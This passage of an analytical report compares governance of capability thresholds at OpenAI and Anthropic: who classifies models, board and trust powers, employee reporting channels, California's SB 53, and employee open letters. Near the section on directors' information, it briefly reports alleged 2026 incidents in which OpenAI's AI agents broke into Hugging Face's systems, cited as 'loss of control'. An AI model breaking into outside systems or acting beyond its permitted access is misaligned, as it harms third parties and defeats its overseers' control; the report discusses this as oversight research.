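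The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, oversees its resources, receives reports of violations and decides how to interpret it. The post has existed since the first version of the policy in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer.

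On paper, this officer has a power that OpenAI's advisers lack, because the decision requires the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's. The policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree. If both must consent, the officer can stop a release, but if the chief executive prevails, the officer can only advise. The officer's separate duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions favors the first reading. But the policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, for how long, or who can remove them. If the officer depends on the chief executive for the job, it may be hard for them to veto a release more than once.

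Anthropic separates amending its policy from classifying models more than OpenAI does. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer can interpret the policy alone, so it matters whether a decision counts as an interpretation or an amendment.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, for example, answers a question about the threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The question was whether a model crosses the threshold if overall progress stays steady only because AI tools make up for a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred. Anthropic decided that it does not, since the two effects might go on offsetting each other. The officer could perhaps have settled this as a judgment call, but Anthropic wrote the answer into the policy, which requires the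 board's approval and makes the reasoning public. This answer makes the threshold harder to reach than the opposite answer would have.

Until October 2024, Anthropic tied its levels to tests specified in advance, and its board approved those tests. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released that month, instead required staff to make a positive case that a model is far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This is a fair point, but the change means that the board approves the definitions while staff choose the evidence.

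Anthropic, like OpenAI, deals with some legal requirements in separate documents. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, a model at either company could meet the terms of the legal document while the company was still arguing about the voluntary one.

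GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. This section compares the written rules of the two companies whose decisions have the fullest public record.

| Scheme | Who recommends | Who decides on placement | Who decides on amendments | Who appoints the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate, on the likelier reading | Chief executive or delegate, after the group's review | Chief executive or delegate |
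| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts where appropriate | Refers to the Preparedness Framework | No approver named; the legal function runs the process | Refers to the Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, on a proposal from both executives and after consulting the Trust | Not stated for the officer; the Trust must approve outside reviewers |

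### The case for letting executives decide

Speed is one reason to leave the decision with executives. OpenAI releases models more often than it used to, and a committee with a veto could delay harmless updates for weeks. It could also delay precautions, whereas an executive acting alone can stop a training run the same night. In 2026 OpenAI did pause internal training and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the need for fast precautions is a much better reason to let executives stop a model alone than to let them release one alone. A company could let its chief executive halt a model alone but require the committee's review before any release, though OpenAI's rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

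Having one person decide also makes accountability clearer, because directors and employees know whom to blame, whereas committee members can blame one another. OpenAI's chief executive can delegate the decision, which reduces this advantage. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for major deployments, but not who made the decision or what the group advised.

A chief executive also has the widest view of the company, from its finances and security to what its rivals are about to release. Most of this information helps in deciding whether a release is worthwhile, but very little of it helps establish whether a model can break into a hardened network. For that, the chief executive depends on reports from staff and probably knows less than the Safety Advisory Group does. The wider view is therefore a good reason to let executives choose the consequence, within whatever limits the scheme sets,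 but not the placement.

### The person who gains from a release

The main objection is that the person who gains from a release also decides the capability level that could prevent it. This can distort the decision even if the person is honest and reads the evidence correctly.

Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company $300 million. If the model is above the threshold and is released without safeguards, the company can expect to lose $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. A chief executive who counts only the company's losses will release the model if the probability that it is above the threshold is less than 30 percent, because 30 percent of $1 billion is $300 million. Someone who counts everyone's losses will release it only if the probability is less than 3 percent, because 3 percent of $10 billion is $300 million. If both conclude from the evidence that the probability is 10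 percent, the first will release the model and the second will wait.

The numbers are invented, but the gap between private and public losses is realistic, because most of the severe harm that OpenAI's framework covers would fall on people outside the company.

A written threshold is supposed to prevent the chief executive from making this calculation. Once a model is classified as High, the company must have sufficient safeguards before release, whatever the delay costs. But the same pressure then applies to the classification. An executive who wants to release the model without those safeguards and still follow the rule has to conclude that the model is below the threshold, and a standard based on "holistic judgment" makes that conclusion easier to reach.

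Amendments attract the same suspicion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework covers. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that one "has to wonder" whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. OpenAI said that persuasion does not meet its criteria for severe harm and that it handles the risk through other policies. Etzioni had no evidence about anyone's motives, and OpenAI's explanation may well be the whole truth. But OpenAI can't answer him by pointing to its procedure, because that procedure gave the final decision to the people he suspected.

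Defenders of executive control can reply that a disaster would hurt the company too, and that executives do sometimes choose the more burdensome label, as OpenAI did with Astra. That choice is evidence against the cynical view that executives always pick the lower classification. It is weaker evidence about borderline cases, where an executive can choose the convenient answer and no one can prove it wrong. A Critical label also has some commercial value, since it is a sign to customers that the model is exceptionally capable.

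Anthropic's second signature partly addresses this problem. Two people are less likely than one to persuade themselves to choose a convenient classification, if their interests differ. Kaplan and McCandlish were well qualified to judge technical evidence, but as co-founders and senior executives they had much the same reasons as the chief executive to want the company to succeed. Anthropic does guard against one conflict in the officer's role by requiring that at least one director receive any staff report that the officer has broken the policy.

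A company could address much of the objection while leaving the final decision with its chief executive. Someone else could appoint the advisers, for terms that the chief executive cannot cut short. The advisers' finding on placement could stand unless the chief executive rejects it in writing and sends the reasons to the board. This would make it harder for the chief executive to deny that a risk exists, though they could still argue that it is worth taking.

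### Checks on the procedure

Companies in other industries often use internal auditors, who check whether managers follow the rules and report to someone other than those managers. Anthropic has similar checks. It regularly reviews its own implementation of the policy, and about once a year it commissions a third party to assess whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The policy doesn't specify who receives the internal review, so outsiders can't tell how independent it is. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions continuing legal and compliance reviews of the company's risk management.

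Anthropic's outside review covers only procedure, not the substance of the company's decisions. A reviewer could therefore find that the company had released a Risk Report without the officer's approval, but would have no grounds to object if both executives had read the report and accepted a weak argument. A procedural review can also only find breaches of what the rules require. OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to approve a release without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so an auditor who found that this had happened might have no violation to report.

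## What boards and trustees can approve, question or reverse

If a chief executive follows the rules but judges a model badly, only someone with authority over the chief executive can correct the mistake. At most companies this is the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal is too drastic for a disagreement about one model's cyber rating, so OpenAI and Anthropic have given their directors narrower powers over their classification schemes. Anthropic has also given some to a trust.

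Directors may have to approve a scheme before it takes effect, or they may only oversee the decisions that others make under it. Oversight sometimes includes the power to reverse those decisions. This power should be treated separately, because a director who can only ask questions has to persuade somebody else to act on the answers.

Suppose that the chief executive places Larch, the invented model, below Level 3 on a Monday and releases it on Tuesday. If directors had to approve placements, the company could not release Larch until they had met. If they have only oversight, they may hear about the placement at next month's meeting and ask why the testers made just one attempt per network, while customers go on using Larch. If they can also reverse the placement, they can order the company to withdraw Larch, but attackers will already have had a month to use it, and if the company has published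 the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. The power to reverse a placement is therefore most useful before a release, but directors can use it then only if somebody tells them about the placement in time.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the first members, so he sat on the body that examined his own decisions. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported that he left in September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

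Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief a board committee on the safety evaluations for major models, and the committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has addressed their concerns. This new arrangement followed the committee's own 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices. The committee had already examined the launch criteria and test results for o1.

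OpenAI also promised to combine its safety rules into a single framework with clear criteria for launches, "approved by the Safety and Security Committee". The committee would have had to approve the scheme itself in advance. But seven months later, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework left amendments to the company's leadership and did not mention approval by the committee. The committee may have approved version 2 without OpenAI recording it, the promised framework may have been a different document, or OpenAI may have dropped the idea.

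Version 2 does let directors question and reverse decisions. OpenAI gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and require reports from the company's leadership. Where necessary, the board "may reverse a decision" or order a different course. Read literally, this means the committee can investigate decisions but only the full board can reverse them.

The word "decision" is broad enough to cover placements and releases. It probably covers amendments too, since leadership decides those through the same process. If so, the board could have put persuasion back into the framework after OpenAI removed it in April 2025. But nobody has to notify the directors before a release. Leadership's decision stands until they act, so it remains in force if they don't hear about it or can't agree.

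The Frontier Governance Framework gives directors less power than the Preparedness Framework does. OpenAI sends material updates "for oversight" to the committee and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the European code, but has not committed to showing either body an update before it takes effect. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the governance of releases, so the board's power to reverse a release presumably carries over. It is less clear that the board could use that power to remove a new definition of Tier 3.

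### What the attorneys general added

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. To do so, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities incorporated there, including OpenAI's nonprofit, whose stated beneficiary is all of humanity. California supervises charitable assets in the state. After the attorneys general pressed OpenAI, it kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The Foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors.

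Delaware and California announced their terms for OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's risk thresholds would allow the release.

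This last point lets the committee stop a model that leadership has placed below High without showing that the placement was wrong. The thresholds set a minimum level of caution, and the committee can add to it. The terms do not give the committee power to release a model that the thresholds would hold back.

The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) goes further, at least in its wording. It requires a contract between the Foundation and the corporation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general, but the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to publish it.

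Whether this right extends to the Preparedness Framework depends on what counts as an action on safety. Under the agreement, the committee's remit is safety processes and practices in the development and deployment of models. Rewriting the definition of Critical looks like a change to such a process, which suggests that the committee could refuse consent. Yet OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework seven months after signing the agreement and still presents updates to the committee only "for oversight". Both may hold if the committee can block any change it objects to but OpenAI does not have to wait for a vote on each one. Such a veto would be weaker than prior approval because it would depend on the committee noticing the change.

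Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. The California agreement supports this, describing the approval right as "consistent with current practice". But the agreements did add outside oversight. OpenAI must give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so it can no longer weaken the committee quietly, although the notice requirement doesn't give the Attorney General a right to approve the change. Disputes under the agreement go to a court in San Francisco.

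### How independent the committee is

Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the corporation's. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, pointed out that the two boards were otherwise identical at the time. The Foundation's directors could dismiss the corporation's directors, but they would mostly have been dismissing themselves. The committee had the same overlap, because its other three members also helped to run the company they were overseeing.

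One of the two partial remedies in the agreements requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. A director who votes to release a model therefore cannot defend the vote by pointing to revenue. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and a director who believes the world is safer with OpenAI in the lead can sincerely argue that a quick release serves that mission. A court would have trouble telling that argument apart from a commercial one.

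The Foundation also had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, did not serve on the corporation's board. The second seems to be Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who has also worked at the US government's center for AI standards. He has joined the Foundation's board and the committee, and the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. He is the second committee member who can assess a technical safety argument himself. But if the original members have all stayed, directors of the corporation still hold three of the committee's five seats.

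### Whether the committee has used its powers

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in a report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Outsiders could not check this at the time. Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he told the Associated Press that its proceedings were confidential and declined to say whether it had ever halted or altered a release.

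He said more under oath in 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to Not for Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, he testified that the committee had used its authority to delay releases. The group calls this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. Given its opposition to the restructuring, the group has little reason to exaggerate how much the committee has done, so its account carries some weight as evidence that the committee has restrained the business.

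It is less clear what the committee asked for in return for allowing the releases, or how strongly leadership resisted. A two-day delay to finish a report would be very different from a two-month delay over an unsafe model. "Request" may also be a polite word for an order. Managers who know that the committee can halt a release will usually agree to its requests, so a strong committee may never need to issue a formal order.

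No public record appears to show the committee or the board changing a placement or an amendment. OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but its post presents these as the company's decisions and does not credit the committee. The post also says OpenAI's determinations "may be" overseen by the committee. That wording is surprisingly weak for a body with an approval right, though it may not have been deliberate.

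### Anthropic's board

Anthropic's board must approve amendments to the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's documents leave unclear whether its board has the same power. Anthropic's rule dates from the policy's first version in 2023 and remains in version 3.4. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer agreed to loosen the definition of a threshold, the change would not take effect until the directors voted for it.

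Anthropic's board approves the scheme but has much less control over placement, where its role is mostly oversight. It receives a Risk Report only after the two executives have approved it, and the policy has no procedure for reversing their decision. The directors could still instruct or dismiss the chief executive under their ordinary powers. OpenAI's board, by contrast, can reverse individual decisions but may have no vote on the scheme.

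A company that wants to release a borderline model can ask for a softer rule or interpret the existing one generously. Anthropic's arrangement guards better against softer rules, while OpenAI's guards better against generous interpretation. GovAI's analysis of version 3.0 suggested that Anthropic could close much of the gap on interpretation, with relatively little downside, by requiring the board to approve deployments above a certain capability level.

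### How the trust gets its influence

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Their main power is to choose directors. Anthropic phased in this power, from one seat to a majority of the board.

The trustees were slow to use their power to appoint directors. By mid-2024 they had chosen only one, and their own number had fallen from five to three, none of them a specialist in AI. But in April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

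This majority strengthens the Trust's right to be consulted on amendments. The directors can adopt an amendment over the trustees' objections, but the trustees appointed most of them. Appointing directors does not, however, let the trustees instruct them. Anthropic's former general counsel Brian Israel has stressed that directors chosen by the Trust owe the same duties to stockholders as other directors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers. A trustee who dislikes an amendment could try to replace a director, but most amendments would not justify doing so.

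### The trust's powers over risk reports

The trustees also have some powers they can use without going through the board. The strongest applies when Anthropic defends a risky decision by comparing itself with other developers, which it calls marginal risk analysis. For example, if a new model would noticeably increase the chance of a biological attack but a rival already sells one that is about as dangerous, Anthropic might argue that holding its own model back would achieve very little. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

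This is a good place for a veto. A developer can always point to the others and argue that it adds only a little risk, and if all of them accept that argument, the total risk may keep rising. People with no stake in Anthropic's sales are better placed to notice when the argument has become an excuse.

The trustees' approval is required only if the comparison plays a "major role" in the decision. Anthropic does not specify who decides whether it does, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how the policy applies. Executives who conclude that a model's absolute risk is low don't need the comparison, so they don't need the trustees' approval. In a borderline case, this gives them a reason to describe the risk as lower than they otherwise might. The trustees can question that description, but they cannot block the decision until someone accepts that their approval is required.

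Since version 3.2 of its policy, in April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the Trust's trustees regularly. If the trustees ask, it must also commission an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, using reviewers they have approved. The reviewing organization may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who work on the review may not be relatives or partners of anyone at the company. The reviewers see a version of the report from which Anthropic has removed only what the law requires it to remove or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights.

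GovAI complained in its analysis of version 3.0 that outside review was compulsory only under narrow conditions. A report had to cover a model capable of dramatically speeding up AI research and also be too heavily redacted for an outsider to assess. The trustees can now order a review of any report. Version 3.4 also lets them decide, even if the executives disagree, that a report is "significantly redacted", which triggers the compulsory review if its models are capable enough.

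Outside reviewers receive a report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have these reviews finished before the directors and trustees consider a report, but does not yet require it. When the trustees' approval is necessary, they may therefore have to either vote without the review or delay the company for a month.

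| Body | Prior approval of the scheme | Oversight of decisions | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee | Uncertain: promised in 2024, absent from the 2025 framework, perhaps covered by the contract of 2025 | Can review decisions and require reports | The board can reverse decisions; the committee can halt releases |
| Anthropic's board | Yes, for every amendment | Receives Risk Reports after executives approve them | No special procedure, only its general authority over executives |
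| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, the board only consults it | Regular briefings, and outside reviews on request | None, but it must approve Risk Reports that rely on comparison with rivals |

### The deployment safety board

How well boards and trustees can use these powers depends on what they know. OpenAI's directors had plenty of formal power in 2022 and 2023, including the power to fire the chief executive, but they sometimes lacked accurate information about the company's safety reviews.

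The deployment safety board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, was supposed to review powerful models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, whose members had to rely on other people to tell them what the safety board had approved.

Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the directors discussed three contentious additions to GPT-4 at a meeting in the winter of 2022. Altman told them that the safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one.

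Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's approval. When the New York Times published a former employee's account of the test in June 2024, Microsoft first denied using the model, then admitted it. By Hagey's account, neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the missing approval during a six-hour board meeting, and the independent directors found out only because an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway as the director was leaving.

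Hagey also described a disagreement over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the safety board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who told her he had not said so.

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked. She also said that the board was not told about ChatGPT in advance and learned of its release from Twitter.

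Much of this comes from people who were in conflict with Altman, and he may have believed what he told them. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied to Toner that an outside law firm had examined the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023 and found that product safety concerns were not the reason. That finding is about why the directors fired him, and they could still have received wrong information a year earlier. Whether Altman was honest matters less here than it did in the dispute over his dismissal, because a director who acts on a false statement makes the same mistake either way.

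### What the directors would have needed

Toner could check the claim about the three additions because Altman had made it in front of her, and a right to demand documents was enough to do so. That right would have been useless for the test in India, because the directors did not know there was anything to ask about. They needed information that did not come through the chief executive, and they got it by luck.

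The episode is good evidence that directors need independent information to use their powers well, but it doesn't show that information is enough. By November 2023 the directors believed they knew enough to fire Altman, and they fired him. Within days he was back and most of them were gone. They had failed to win over the employees and investors the company depended on.

Defenders of the present arrangements can reply, with good evidence, that today's overseers have much better access than Toner did. OpenAI's committee has regular contact with the company's safety and security teams and can require reports. As chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees. He receives all the information the corporation's directors regularly get, and anything else they receive about safety.

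But this last right entitles Kolter only to what the corporation's directors receive, and in 2022 they received nothing about the test in India. If management leaves something out of the board papers, he will be as poorly informed as the directors.

The California agreement also requires the corporation to give the Foundation free access to its models, research and employees when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this access to have people it chooses test a model, without relying on the Capabilities Report that goes to leadership. There is no public sign that it has done so.

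Anthropic's directors and trustees receive each Risk Report and the internal criticism of it, so the executives cannot show them only a finished argument. The directors also receive quarterly updates on reports that staff have broken the policy. If Anthropic skipped a required step, as Microsoft did in India, an employee would have a formal way to report it to the board. The trustees can add their own reviewers. As written, these arrangements are clearly better than those OpenAI's directors had in 2022.

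In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and they don't establish what the committee knew. A trial might show how many of the 80 incidents management reported to the committee, and how quickly.

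OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, extensive access to its models, training data and staff. They could become the independent source that the directors lacked in 2022. However, much of their work will mainly help the company's own researchers, whom ITPro identifies as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings. Kolter's committee will also receive the public reports, but perhaps only after a release. OpenAI could avoid that delay by having the assessors send their findings to the committee and management at the same time.

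## What employees can see, say and stop

Employees sometimes know about a skipped safety step before the board does, as the hallway conversation about Microsoft's test in India showed. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives employees a vote on a capability level, a model's placement or a release.

A company may simply tell employees what executives have decided, as OpenAI did with its five levels at an all-hands meeting in July 2024. It may ask for their views or give them a right to read certain documents and complain about breaches. Employees can also act uninvited, by signing a joint letter or resigning.

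The only rights that employees have under standing procedures at both companies are to get information and to complain. Executives decide when to hold a meeting or ask for feedback, and letters and resignations follow no procedure. Anthropic is a partial exception because it asks staff to comment on every Risk Report, but executives don't have to act on the comments, and the policy has no similar step for amendments.

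### What staff may read

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, though it can withhold highly sensitive information. The framework sets no deadline for providing the summary, so employees might receive it after the model is released.

This right could still be useful, because an employee who reads that the group advised against a release, and then sees the model go on sale unchanged, can infer that leadership overruled its advisers. OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the public when that happens. But the employee couldn't report the decision as a breach, because the framework lets leadership reject the advice.

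Anthropic's staff don't have to ask for its Risk Reports. Until July 2026, the company's policy required it to share the complete reports with all regular-clearance staff. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the rest of the regular-clearance staff a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information matters to its risk assessment but is too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows. That concern is reasonable, but the policy doesn't specify who chooses the 200 or whether any of them must come from outside the teams that wrote the report. The employees who could lose access to the complete reports had no formal say in the change.

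### Where a complaint goes

If an OpenAI employee discovers that colleagues omitted a required test before the company classified a model below High, the Preparedness Framework directs the employee to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). How that policy applies depends largely on whether the omission was deliberate.

OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. When an employee reports a violation, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally updates the employee within 30 days. It checks that the investigators have no conflict of interest. They collect documents, interview the people involved and discuss the outcome with an appropriate manager. They may also notify the board's Audit Committee.

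If the omission looks like an honest mistake, the report is more likely to count as an "AI Safety Concern", a category that includes noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. The compliance team reviews it with specialists and may take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. This process has no 30-day target, and OpenAI states that it is "not considered a formal investigation". That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's promise in the framework to investigate reported noncompliance appropriately.

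The policy's earlier version (OpenAI, 2024) listed violations of company policies on AI safety without requiring intent. OpenAI may have narrowed the wording so that it could correct honest mistakes without treating anyone as a wrongdoer. But intent is hard to judge at the start, and an employee who reports a missing test may not know why it is missing.

An employee who thinks leadership misread the evidence has even less recourse. The compliance team aims to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the framework, leadership is the right decision-maker, so the team can close the matter without judging whether the model belongs at High. OpenAI also reminds staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is fair, but it leaves the procedure much better suited to complaints about skipped steps than to complaints that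 a model was misclassified.

OpenAI prohibits retaliation against people who refuse to take part in misconduct. This protection is the closest its staff come to being able to stop something, and it covers only their own work.

At Anthropic, staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. A director must receive any complaint about the officer, but no such rule covers complaints about the chief executive. An employee who suspects the chief executive can go to the other executive instead of the officer, but that executive may well work under the chief executive too.

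If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may notify the public. Anthropic's updated reporting policy, published in March 2026, added a way for staff to ask informally whether something would be a violation. This should help people who have seen something odd but aren't ready to accuse a colleague.

Anthropic's reporting channel covers only its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, noted that Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published. In its advice on OpenAI's policy, AIWI also warned that an internal policy usually gives employees no right they can enforce in court, because most US technology companies can dismiss staff at will. It cited research by Kohn and others in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90 percent of corporate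 retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If nearly all whistleblowers tell their employer first, people who reported internally will make up most of the cases even if the risk is the same, so the figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator.

### What California's law adds

Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025), a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An employee who reports such a failure to the authorities is therefore reporting a violation of law, and California's general whistleblower statute protects all employees who do that.

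The act gives extra protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can also report a danger even if no law has been broken, provided they have reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial and comes from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with the power to investigate.

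A large developer must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. A complaint about a chief executive should still reach the rest of the board, though perhaps not for three months.

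An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses in the act. The term "covered employees" could mean only a small safety team or include everyone who works on information security. The act doesn't protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a reported danger breaks no law. The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, which is less than 0.002 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, since a developer must make more than $500 million a year to count as large. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more.

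It is also somewhat unclear which promises the law covers. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the act, so an employee who reports a breach of that document is fairly likely to be covered. But the rule that halts development at Critical is in the older Preparedness Framework. A lawyer could argue that the newer document includes parts of the older one by referring to it, but an employee deciding whether to risk their career would probably want more certainty.

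| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Employees and others who work for OpenAI | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Compliance, managers and others; some reach the board |
| Anthropic's noncompliance reporting | Anthropic staff | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a director if the report is about the officer |
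| California's act | All employees for breaches of the act; covered employees for catastrophic risks as well | Breaches of the act, and dangers above a high threshold of harm | The attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company |

### Two letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Six signed anonymously, as The Hill noted. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept staff quiet.

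TechRepublic lists their four demands. Companies should stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company, regulators or independent organizations. They should also support open criticism and end retaliation. All four demands concerned the freedom to speak, and none involved changing a capability level, a test or a consequence.

OpenAI had already responded to an outcry by saying it would release former staff from non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company. It had required departing employees to sign these agreements to keep shares they had already earned, according to The Information. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed the letter, gave the company credit for the change but said staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages" (The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections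 to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*). Whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, and Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about them that August.

OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. These steps meet much of the first demand. OpenAI only partly meets the second, because it protects anonymous reports inside the company and reports to public authorities, but generally not disclosures to independent organizations. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed, because the dispute over departing employees' shares was already putting pressure on OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against bills with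 whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had many more signatories and the companies' support. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. The count had reached 1,224 by the next day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and Willison later put it at 1,324.

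OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. The letter is therefore poor evidence that employees can sway a reluctant management. It was addressed to Washington and did not ask any company to change its thresholds. Four months later, OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds with a similar aim, but there is no public sign that the signatories influenced the proposal's design.

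Even so, many signatories were cautious. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the day the letter was published, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Almost a quarter withheld their names, even though a chief executive had signed the letter. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers rather than from their employer.

Resigning has greater drawbacks. When the AI researcher Jan Leike and the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger left OpenAI in 2024, both said the company was putting product development ahead of safety (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). An employee who resigns can warn the public, but can no longer see test results or criticize the company from inside.

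Employees have the most power when many of them might leave together. After the OpenAI board that oversaw Sam Altman fired him in November 2023, that power helped him return as chief executive. Collective action can reverse a board's decision, but it won't necessarily favor caution.

### Whether feedback has changed a level

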